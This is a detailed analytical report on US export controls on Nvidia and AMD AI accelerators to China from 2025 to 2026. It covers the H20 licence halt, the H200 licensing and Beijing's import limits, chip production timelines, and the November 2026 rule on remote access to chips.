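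H20 sales stopped at once. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of the chips in the first ten weeks of the quarter, about 12 per cent of its data-centre revenue for the whole quarter. It could not ship another $2.5 billion before the quarter ended, and the government allowed no grace period for selling existing stock, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Nvidia therefore lost 35 per cent of the roughly $7.1 billion in H20 sales it would have made that quarter, even though the letter arrived late in the quarter.

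An ordinary savings clause would not have helped Nvidia much, because most of its unsold H20s were in storage or still in production. The clause in BIS's 2024 amendments, for example, protected only goods already on a dock, aboard a carrier or travelling to a port.

Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, of which $1.9 billion was for H20 inventory and $2.6 billion for orders it had placed with suppliers. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had first expected a charge of $5.5 billion but found other uses for some of the materials.

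Huang told investors in May that the remaining stock could not "be sold or repurposed" (Fortune, 2025), but in the following quarter Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China, according to its August filing. The sale allowed it to reverse $180 million of the write-off, about 9 per cent of the portion that covered inventory. A chip designed for one country can therefore be sold elsewhere, at least in modest numbers and when better accelerators are scarce. Nvidia did not name the customer or disclose how many chips it bought.

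Nvidia could not replace its restricted chip as quickly in 2025 as it had before, because the timing now depended on negotiations as well as engineering. In 2022 and 2023 its engineers could read the thresholds in a published rule and design a chip just below them. The 2025 letter gave no figure for a forbidden "combination" of memory and interconnect, and Nvidia warned in its quarterly filing in late May that it might be unable to create a competitive product the government would approve. In July it announced an RTX Pro graphics processor for China, but Huang presented it as a product for simulating factories and training robots. By 22 August he was discussing a more direct successor, which reporters called the B30A, with the Trump administration. Fortune (2025) reported that he said the decision was up to the government.

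### The reversal of July 2025

On 14 July, 96 days after the letter, Nvidia announced that it was applying for H20 licences and that the government had assured it of approval. The government had not withdrawn the licence requirement. At the end of the month, the Commerce Department had still not approved any of the applications, according to Reuters's sources, as summarised by OODA Loop, a technology news site. Some reports nevertheless treated the assurance as approval. For example, Kurtenbach (2025), in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*, wrote that Nvidia had won permission to sell.

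Nvidia received the first licences in August, according to its filing. Fortune (2025) dated them to July, but Nvidia, as the recipient, is the better source. The licences covered only certain H20 products and certain Chinese customers.

US officials also said that they expected the government to receive 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from licensed H20 sales. By late August, Nvidia had permission to sell to some customers, but the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. The payment's legal basis was doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control act forbids fees for licence applications.

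### Would a restart have taken nine months?

Nvidia cancelled its H20 orders after the April letter and released its reserved production slots, which TSMC gave to other products, according to reports collected by TrendForce (2025). At his press conference in Beijing on 16 July, Huang said that going from a new order through wafer production to a delivered AI supercomputer "can take up to nine months". News outlets often left out the "up to". He also said at the event that increasing supply would take "a few months".

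Based on the production times in the previous chapter, how soon chips can be supplied depends on which production steps remain. Nvidia's stock included finished H20s and chips that still needed packaging, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Won’t Restart China H20 AI Chip Production, Says Report*.

| Starting point | Remaining steps | Time to a running server |
|---|---|---|
| Finished H20s | Server assembly, shipping, installation | 7–9 weeks |
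| Finished dies, with memory available | Packaging and testing, then the steps above | 13–15 weeks |
| New wafers, with memory ready in time | Wafer production, then the steps above | 27–35 weeks |
| New wafers and new memory, started together | Memory production, then the steps above | 39–41 weeks |

Huang's nine months, or 39 weeks, referred to delivery, so the comparison should exclude the four weeks of installation included in these times. Without installation, a restart in which the memory makers also begin from nothing takes 35 to 37 weeks on the longest path, which leaves only two to four weeks for an order to wait before production starts. That wait seems short, since TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025) reports that TSMC's lines for this process were full and that even its most urgent class of order had trouble getting priority.

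If the memory had been ready in time, delivery would have taken 23 to 31 weeks, leaving two to four of the nine months for the queue. The memory could have been ready, because Nvidia had recently switched the H20 to a newer type and the supplier, SK Hynix, said it could respond quickly. Nine months was therefore a realistic estimate for new chips, though Huang also had a commercial reason to encourage customers to order early.

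The H20s in stock would have run out before new production arrived. Reuters's sources put the stock at 600,000 to 700,000 chips. At the 2024 rate of about a million a year, that would have lasted seven to eight months, almost until new production arrived. Estimates within China varied more widely. Most of those collected by Geopolitechs put the available supply at 300,000 to 400,000, which would have lasted about four or five months and left China without new H20s for about as long.

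In the second half of July, Nvidia reportedly ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC. TrendForce was cautious about this report because its survey of suppliers had found no increase in demand. If TSMC had started the wafers immediately, the first servers would have been running between late January and early May 2026.

### Licences without sales

Beijing intervened before Nvidia could make much use of its licences. At the end of July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company for questioning over concerns that the H20 might contain tracking technology or a way to disable it remotely. Huang denied that it did and said the questions had surprised him. In August the authorities urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, and about a week later Nvidia asked suppliers to stop work on it, according to reports collected by Patria.cz, a Czech financial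 news site. The suppliers were Amkor, which did some of the packaging; Samsung, which made memory; and the server maker Foxconn.

Nvidia said only that it constantly managed its supply chain in response to market conditions. Goel confirms in *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China* that H20 production ended in late August, about a month after the reported order for 300,000 chips. Making a wafer alone takes at least 14 weeks, so TSMC could not have finished any of those chips by then.

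China probably had motives besides security. The government had long wanted companies to buy domestic accelerators, and shares in the Chinese chip designer Cambricon rose by as much as 20 per cent on news that work on the H20 had stopped. American officials had also said publicly that they were allowing the H20 because it was a weaker product and because they wanted to hold back Huawei. Geopolitechs reported that these remarks spread on Chinese social media and damaged Nvidia's image. A Chinese company that bought H20s in August 2025 therefore risked displeasing its own government and had no assurance that Washington would let it buy more.

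When Nvidia filed its quarterly report in late August, 140 days after the letter and 44 days after announcing the reversal, it had shipped nothing under the new licences. American officials had stopped the sales with only a letter, but to resume them Nvidia needed a licence for each customer, an order from that customer and no objection from the Chinese government. To sell more than its existing stock, it also needed new production slots at TSMC. Washington had little influence over any of these requirements except the licences.

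Nvidia sold few H20s in the quarter to October, but not because it lacked chips. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said in August that the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if the political obstacles eased. In November she reported sales of about $50 million, roughly 1 per cent of its H20 sales in the ten weeks before the April letter.

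## The H200 licences of 2026

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an accelerator with almost seven times the arithmetic performance of the H20. Nvidia had hundreds of thousands of H200s in stock, so it could start supplying Chinese companies without designing or making new chips. The US government took 38 days to publish the necessary rule and about five months to approve exports of some 880,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips. The Chinese government let in only a small number. When Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong.

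### What the January rule required

Trump wanted a 25 per cent fee for the US government in return for allowing the sales, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters that met several conditions.

One was a volume cap. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many H200s as it had shipped to customers for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in TPP and counts American shipments from the chip's first sale to the date of the licence application. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2.1 million H200s worldwide by the end of 2025 and that 75 per cent of them were in the United States. That gives a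 limit of:

2,100,000 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 787,500

Nvidia does not publish sales by chip model, so IFP thought the limit could be as high as one million chips. It did not expect the limit to rise much afterwards, because American buyers were moving to newer chips.

An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips' performance and security before export. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but exports to China from outside the United States still faced a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia therefore had to send the chips to China through the United States, which added a second flight and the laboratory's testing time to every delivery.

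The detour also gave the government a way to collect its 25 per cent. On 14 January it imposed a tariff at that rate on H200s entering the United States on their way to China. A tariff on imports appears to avoid the constitutional problem with the 15 per cent payment on H20 sales.

The Chinese buyer had to have export compliance procedures, including checks on its own customers, according to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security. Finally, the exporter had to certify, with supporting data, that its sales would not reduce American supply. This certification had two parts:

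- The exports would not delay any order from a customer in the United States for any of the exporter's advanced chips.
- The exports would not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for users in the United States.

IFP points out that both parts cover far more than accelerators, since processors for phones, servers and gaming also count as advanced chips. But both parts protect only chips for use in the United States, and many American companies also run data centres abroad. BIS said it would routinely check what exporters certified, but it published no method for deciding whether a sale to China would reduce American supply.

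### Two million orders for 700,000 chips

Nvidia began planning shipments before the rule existed. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported on 22 December that the company wanted to send 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock within about eight weeks. Orders for newly produced chips would open in the second quarter of 2026.

By the end of December, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters. The stock included about 100,000 GH200s, which combine a Hopper accelerator with an Nvidia CPU. At the planned price of about $27,000 each, the orders were worth about $54 billion. An eight-chip H200 module would cost about 1.5 million yuan, compared with 1.2 million for the much weaker H20 module.

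The H200 has 6.7 times the computing performance of the H20 when both are measured in the same way, which is close to the factor of six that Reuters's sources gave. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives a factor of 13 because it uses a figure for the H200 that assumes sparsity and one for the H20 that does not.

The orders were at least twice what the volume cap was likely to allow. Nvidia needed at most about 300,000 H200s beyond its stock to reach the cap. It had made about 250,000 by early March, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026).

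Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a congressional committee on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. Nvidia said the same week that it had licences for "small amounts". In early March it reportedly stopped making the H200 and moved its capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin. In mid-March Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced that production would restart because Chinese regulators had given their approval.

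### How Nvidia made 250,000 chips so quickly

Early March was only about 12 weeks after Trump's announcement, but a blank wafer takes about 20 to 26 weeks to become finished chips. Production of a chip ready on 5 March would therefore have started between early September and mid-October 2025, when Nvidia had no prospect of a licence under the existing policy. One of Reuters's sources also said that TSMC would not begin work on the additional chips until the second quarter of 2026.

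Nvidia probably finished chips that were already partly made. IFP estimates that combined sales of the H100 and H200, which use the same logic die, fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, so Nvidia could easily have had unused dies in storage. IFP's industry sources also said that Amkor was doing most of the packaging of H200s for China, so Nvidia could increase output without waiting for TSMC's packaging capacity.

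Some of the dies may have come from the 300,000 H20s that Nvidia reportedly ordered shortly before it stopped making that chip. If the H20 uses the same die as the H200, and Nvidia had not yet disabled any part of the die, TSMC could have completed those wafers for the H200 instead. This is conjecture, but the timing and the number of chips are consistent with it.

Even with a supply of finished dies, 12 weeks is short. If packaging began on 8 December, the day of the announcement, and took six weeks, the first chips would have been ready on 19 January. The rest would have had to follow in the next 45 days, at about 5,600 a day, or roughly two-fifths of the 400,000 accelerators a month estimated earlier for TSMC. If packaging began on 6 January, when Reuters reported that Nvidia was increasing H200 production, the rate would have had to exceed 15,000 a day, which is higher than the estimate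 for all of TSMC's accelerators.

Some of the chips were therefore probably in packaging before Trump's announcement, or the figure of 250,000 includes unfinished ones. The 250,000 could also overlap with the 700,000 already in stock, since TrendForce gives it only as the number produced "so far". IFP adds the two figures, so its total stock of 950,000 should be treated as a maximum.

Part-finished stock would also explain TrendForce's claim that Nvidia could restore H200 capacity within about three months of a change in policy and use its inventory in the meantime. Making an accelerator from a blank wafer takes longer than three months, but Nvidia could get stored dies packaged and tested in that time. It could also secure new production slots in that time, though the chips would arrive later.

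Nvidia needed HBM as well as dies. Each H200 has six stacks of HBM, so 250,000 of them use 1.5 million stacks. The stacks take even longer to make than the dies, so Nvidia must have used ones that its suppliers had already made or started. If those stacks could have gone into a newer accelerator, American customers may have had to wait longer for it.

### Unit rivalry and capacity rivalry

IFP tried to work out when a sale to China reduces American supply. It calls this "diversion", but "displacement" is clearer because "diversion" usually means getting controlled chips to a forbidden user. IFP analyses finished chips and new production separately.

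Selling a finished H200 to China displaces an American buyer only if an American customer would have bought it at the same price. IFP found weak evidence that such customers existed. Companies were buying few new Hopper chips, but they were fully using the ones they had, and the median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later. American online shops charged $30,000 to $34,000 for the chip, more than the $27,000 price offered to China, but some large customers could reportedly buy it for $17,000 to $19,000. BIS is better placed than IFP to settle the question because it can ask Nvidia for its actual prices and pending orders.

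According to IFP, new H200 production reduces the supply of chips to American customers only if three conditions hold: the H200 shares an input with a chip made for those customers, that input is scarce, and they would otherwise have benefited from it. IFP considered it highly likely that H200 production in 2026 met all three. The three main HBM makers had sold their output for the year, and Nvidia had reserved more than half of TSMC's expected CoWoS output. About 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power was in the United States.

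How soon the loss appears depends on what the two chips share. Under unit rivalry, they need the same part or process, so each unit used for one is unavailable for the other. Under capacity rivalry, they need different parts, but manufacturers make those parts with largely the same equipment, which IFP defines as an overlap of roughly 70 per cent or more.

| Input | Chips in unit rivalry with the H200 | Chips in capacity rivalry with the H200 |
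|---|---|---|
| HBM | Nvidia B200, AMD MI325X and Google TPU v7, which use the same eight-layer HBM3e stacks | Amazon Trainium3, with 12-layer stacks; Nvidia Rubin, with the newer HBM4 |
| Packaging | Google TPU v7 and AMD MI355X, which use the same version of CoWoS | Nvidia Blackwell and Rubin, which use another version |
| Logic wafers | None | Blackwell, Rubin, TPU v7 and Trainium3; TSMC's processes share 85–90 per cent of their tools |

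When two chips compete for the same part, making more of one reduces output of the other sooner if a single company controls that part. Nvidia buys the same HBM stacks for the H200 and the B200, so it can use a delivery for either product without asking any supplier to change what it makes. If it uses the stacks for H200s, fewer B200s will come out of packaging, possibly within weeks.

Capacity rivalry takes effect only after TSMC or the memory makers change what they produce. According to IFP, memory makers negotiate volumes 6 to 12 months in advance, and TSMC's customers start discussing advanced capacity two to three years before production. The new parts then take a full production cycle to make. IFP therefore expects capacity rivalry to matter if Chinese demand for the H200 lasts, and to matter much less during a short production run.

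The reported move to Vera Rubin in March 2026 shows how slow redirecting production can be. TSMC makes the H200 in its 5-nanometre family of processes and Rubin in a 3-nanometre one, so it could not turn unfinished H200 wafers into Rubins. If it started a Rubin wafer instead of an H200 wafer on 5 March, the chip would have been ready between late July and early September. IFP regards the move as direct evidence of a trade-off between the two products. It is good evidence that Nvidia saw a trade-off, but it does not show how many Rubins Nvidia gained.

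Supply does not necessarily shift quickly between chips that use the same parts, either. Google's TPU v7 needs the same version of CoWoS packaging as the H200, but TSMC runs most of those packaging lines and decides how to divide their capacity, so Nvidia can't take slots from Google on its own.

### Six memory stacks or eight

IFP's main calculation uses the HBM stacks that the H200 shares with the B200. An H200 has six of these stacks and a B200 has eight. If Nvidia makes 100,000 H200s for China, the number of B200s it can't make is:

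100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000

The United States loses fewer chips than China gains, but the B200 is much faster. On 8-bit numbers, without sparsity, it performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H200. The ratio of computing power lost to computing power exported is therefore:

(75,000 × 4,500) ÷ (100,000 × 1,979) = 1.7

The ratio is higher for some other American chips. IFP puts it at almost 2 for AMD's MI355X and Amazon's Trainium3, and at almost 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200. These comparisons are rougher because the MI355X and Trainium3 use a different 8-bit format. The losses would also depend on suppliers changing their production.

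The calculation assumes that the supply of HBM3e is fixed, so IFP says its figures are maximums. If memory makers can produce more in response to Chinese orders, or if Nvidia has spare stacks, some H200s can be made without displacing B200s, and the ratio of American losses to Chinese gains falls in proportion. The United States loses more computing power than China gains only if at least 59 per cent of the memory comes from B200s that American customers would have received.

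That threshold also matters for IFP's third condition. If Nvidia sold the missing B200s in the same proportions as the world's existing AI computing power, 75 per cent would have gone to the United States. Even if the memory supply were fixed, the American loss would be about 1.3 times the Chinese gain, and other countries would bear the rest of the loss. IFP assumes the United States would bear nearly all of the loss, partly because the largest new data centres are there.

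Nvidia disagrees with this argument. Its spokesperson told Reuters that licensed H200 sales would have "no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States". This is plausible for finished chips that few American companies wanted. It is harder to believe for new production, because Nvidia could not meet demand and moved capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin when Chinese approvals failed to arrive. TechInsights also concluded in December 2025 that Chinese orders would compete directly with those of existing customers.

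If the fixed-supply assumption held for the first 250,000 new chips, Nvidia gave up as many as 187,500 B200s to make them. IFP judged that Nvidia had probably taken the capacity from American customers. But if Nvidia used stored dies, the new chips needed no new wafer capacity in early 2026. They would then have reduced B200 production only by using memory and perhaps packaging capacity, and the reduction would be smaller if Nvidia had already bought some of the memory for Hopper chips it could not sell.

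### Licences from Washington

BIS approved far more chips than Nvidia shipped. By 11 May 2026 it had granted 21 applications covering 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked for more than 3.4 million, so BIS approved about a quarter. The approved total is within IFP's estimate of 817,000 to one million chips for both companies under the volume cap, so the cap may be why BIS approved no more.

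These figures became public only in November, when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Tencent, Baidu and BYD were approved for all the chips they had requested, while Alibaba had requested about 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The records do not cover deliveries, and the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

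In May, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had American approval but none had received a chip. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. Shipments had begun within roughly the previous two months. BIS was still adding buyers, including a subsidiary of the telecoms company ZTE.

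Nvidia said in November that review and licensing had taken "more than half a year". That is hard to reconcile with the small licences it already had in February, but it may be accurate for the process as a whole. Several departments took part in the review, and any of them could object to an application.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026 that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to a summary by Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. Stanciuc had not independently verified the report.

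If the account is correct, the speed of licensing depended partly on how much disagreement one official was willing to override, so the same licence could take weeks or months under the same rule. The report probably concerns applications made after the House records end in May, so it can't explain why BIS approved 880,000 chips in the first five months. Faster approvals in the summer and autumn would have made little difference to deliveries, because Chinese companies already had licences for many more chips than Beijing would let them import.

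### Imports into China

Soon after Trump's announcement, Chinese officials began asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and for what, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. One proposal would have required companies to buy a certain number of Chinese accelerators with every H200. As with the H20, the government wanted to limit dependence on American chips and protect domestic suppliers, but this time Chinese companies had no domestic equivalent.

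It is unclear when Beijing first gave permission. Huang spoke of regulatory approvals in March. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prioritise Chinese processors for running finished models. On 21 August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received the first import approvals. The March approvals may have allowed companies to buy the chips in principle but not to import them.

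The August approvals were also narrow. James reported that each company had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, so a company could own an H200 legally under American law and still be unable to install it at home. The House records list 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, so the 100,000 figure may not cover all its licences.

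By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each over the previous few months. The chips in Hong Kong had the arithmetic performance of about 264,000 B200s.

Kessler's testimony about "very few" shipments covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to the South China Morning Post, so most of the chips must have arrived after mid-July if they travelled under American licences. Nvidia had apparently not yet recorded most of them as sold. At $27,000 each, they would have brought in about $16 billion, but Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. In the previous quarter, these sales had been less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue.

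At the same price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips, but this is only a rough guide to H200 deliveries. Financial Express reports that the total includes other Hopper products, and Nvidia may have recorded some sales before the chips reached the mainland.

Some companies that could not import enough H200s bought small quantities through intermediaries, and by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of the chips, CNA reported. That was about three times the price a year earlier and four times what Nvidia had planned to charge for an eight-chip module, although a complete server includes other parts. As an alternative, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a list price of over $35 billion.

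### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang, the company's strongest advocate of sales to China, had left the previous week, and the US government had announced its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November.

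An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators. The company set up a board committee on national security and export controls that day. Weak sales may have made the decision easier, since licensed Hopper products brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, but Nvidia has not confirmed either explanation.

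The US government had not publicly ordered the halt. Nvidia told the Associated Press that it had stopped despite its existing approvals, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said three days after Kress's announcement that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed. Nvidia did not have to publish a rule, give notice or wait for a licence to expire, so a seller can end supply as quickly as a government can.

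### Washington, Beijing and the factories

The table measures each event's delay from Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025. Where the exact date of an event is not public, the table uses the date of the report or testimony.

| Date | Event | Who controlled the timing | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2026 | Rule published and in force | Washington | 38 |
| 24 February | No sales yet; first small licences that week | Washington | 78 |
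| 5 March | Report of 250,000 new chips and a halt to production | Nvidia and its suppliers | 87 |
| 11 May | 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs approved | Washington | 154 |
| 14 July | "Minimal" exports | Washington and Beijing | 218 |
| 21 August | Report of first import approvals | Beijing | 256 |
| 17 November | End of shipments | Nvidia | 344 |

Washington caused most of the delay at first. Nvidia could not export chips already in its warehouses until BIS published the rule and granted licences. Nvidia missed its mid-February target, but Beijing had not yet agreed to any purchases, so faster licensing alone might not have been enough.

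From May, Beijing's restrictions mattered more than Washington's. Nvidia and AMD had American approval for almost 880,000 chips, and Nvidia may have had as many as 950,000 H200s available. If Beijing had admitted all the licensed chips on 11 May, and they had already passed their American tests, buyers with enough servers, space and power could have had them in use seven to nine weeks later. But Chinese companies were still waiting for most of them 190 days after that date, when Nvidia ended the shipments.

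Production would have caused a delay only if both governments had allowed much larger sales. Chinese companies wanted at least 1.3 million more H200s than Nvidia had in stock at the end of 2025. After using up any spare dies, Nvidia would have had to wait a full production cycle for new wafers. The volume cap ruled out most of those orders before TSMC had to allocate capacity for them.

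## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

While some 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong, Chinese companies were renting time on Nvidia's most advanced chips, owned by data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries. This appeared to be legal until 19 November 2026, when the US government began requiring licences for large arrangements of this kind. Within about a week, Nvidia had reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, but data centres that already served Chinese customers had until February 2027 to obtain a licence.

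### Renting instead of buying

A company that rents an accelerator sends its program and data over the internet to a data centre, which runs the program. The company then downloads the results, without ever taking possession of the chip. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that "providing computational capacity" was not subject to its regulations because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

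Since 2023 BIS had required a licence for advanced chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. That wording did not expressly stop a Malaysian company from buying H100s and renting them to a Chinese one. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted these imports, but BIS never enforced it.

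The share of China's computing power that came from rented chips is uncertain. Customs records show which country a server enters, but not who uses it afterwards. The revenue of Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary is a poor measure of renting because it includes some of Nvidia's sales to Taiwan and China. That revenue rose 72 per cent to $104 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses trade statistics to estimate the value of AI servers reaching China through other countries, but excludes chips that stay in Malaysia for remote use.

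The investment bank Jefferies expected the new rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), which took the figure from TechCrunch and did not give the bank's method. Assuming Nvidia earns about $50,000 per accelerator, including the equipment sold with it, that is the revenue from roughly 880,000 to 1.24 million accelerators. Nvidia's current chips have at least twice the H200's arithmetic performance, so the combined performance of these accelerators would be at least three or four times that of the H200s in Hong Kong.

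The estimate covers future sales, so it can't show what share of China's existing computing power was rented. It may also include sales to data centres in Southeast Asia that have no Chinese customers but now need a licence. Even so, renting would probably have given Chinese companies far more computing power than the H200 licences had.

### Why 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s

The main part of the rule applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "covered companies" with more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Covered companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is equivalent to:

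12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide access to 757 H100s without exceeding the limit, but not 758. TechCrunch rounded this to 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review calculated the number for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
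| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 accelerators | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit is low for a company that wants to train a large model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

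A Chinese company might try to stay below the limit by renting 757 H100s from each of several data centres. BIS therefore adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance workloads as one system, even if their only connection is digital. Unconnected clusters could still be useful for running finished models, since each request needs only a few chips, but they would be much less useful for training a single large model.

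### What a chip seller has to know

Before this rule, a seller mainly had to check its own customer. Now it also has to find out who that customer's customers are and who owns or controls them. If a data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers renting to a company that trains or provides models for a covered company. A Singaporean start-up that trains a model for a Chinese client could therefore count towards the limit.

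The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. According to WilmerHale, BIS makes no exception for foreign data centres that American companies operate.

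Officials review applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply. BIS did exempt computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media companies. To qualify, the supplier must report the arrangement, and the system can't generate new content. Under this exemption, ByteDance could rent chips to choose which videos TikTok shows its users, but not for a chatbot.

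The rule does not cover data centres in the United States because chips installed there have not been exported. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Five countries and the foundries

Under a second requirement, based only on destination, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies this in the text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by citing a high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

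Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in these five countries without this licence. The supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, products, quantities and TPP. Microsoft could therefore continue to equip a data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor would have to wait for a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. The 2023 rule had already covered the Emirates.

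The third part concerns Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. Foundries and packaging companies previously had several ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, such as vouching for some characteristics of the finished chip. The new rule removes two of these ways if the designer or its parent is in one of the five countries or in a country that already faced restrictions on advanced chips (National Law Review, 2026). The designer itself generally needs "approved" or "authorized" status.

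This change also affects designers outside China. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli companies that lack approved status, because they can't qualify as authorised. Wafers take months to make, so a foundry could need a licence to ship chips it began making in the summer.

### Three days' notice and 90 days to obtain a licence

BIS replaced the AI Diffusion Rule 18 months after deciding not to enforce it, and gave companies three days' notice of the new rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated Sunday, 15 November. BIS filed the rule for public inspection the next day, and the rule took effect on publication on 19 November. Companies may have had some informal warning, because The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported the plan before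 the release.

| Date | Event | Days after the rule took effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | Rule filed for public inspection | –3 | Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) |
| 19 November | Rule in force | 0 | Morrison Foerster |
| 1 December | First monthly reports due for the five countries | 12 | Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) |
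| 21 December | Last day to complete shipments already under way | 32 | Dechert |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close | 61 | Morrison Foerster |
| 17 February | Existing data centres must have a licence | 90 | Calculated from the rule |

The savings clause lasts 30 days. The 30th day is a Saturday, which is presumably why Dechert gives the following Monday as the deadline. The clause covers only goods that were aboard a carrier under an actual order on 19 November, so it excludes servers that were still at the factory. Air freight and customs take about a week, so 30 days is long enough for most servers that were already in transit.

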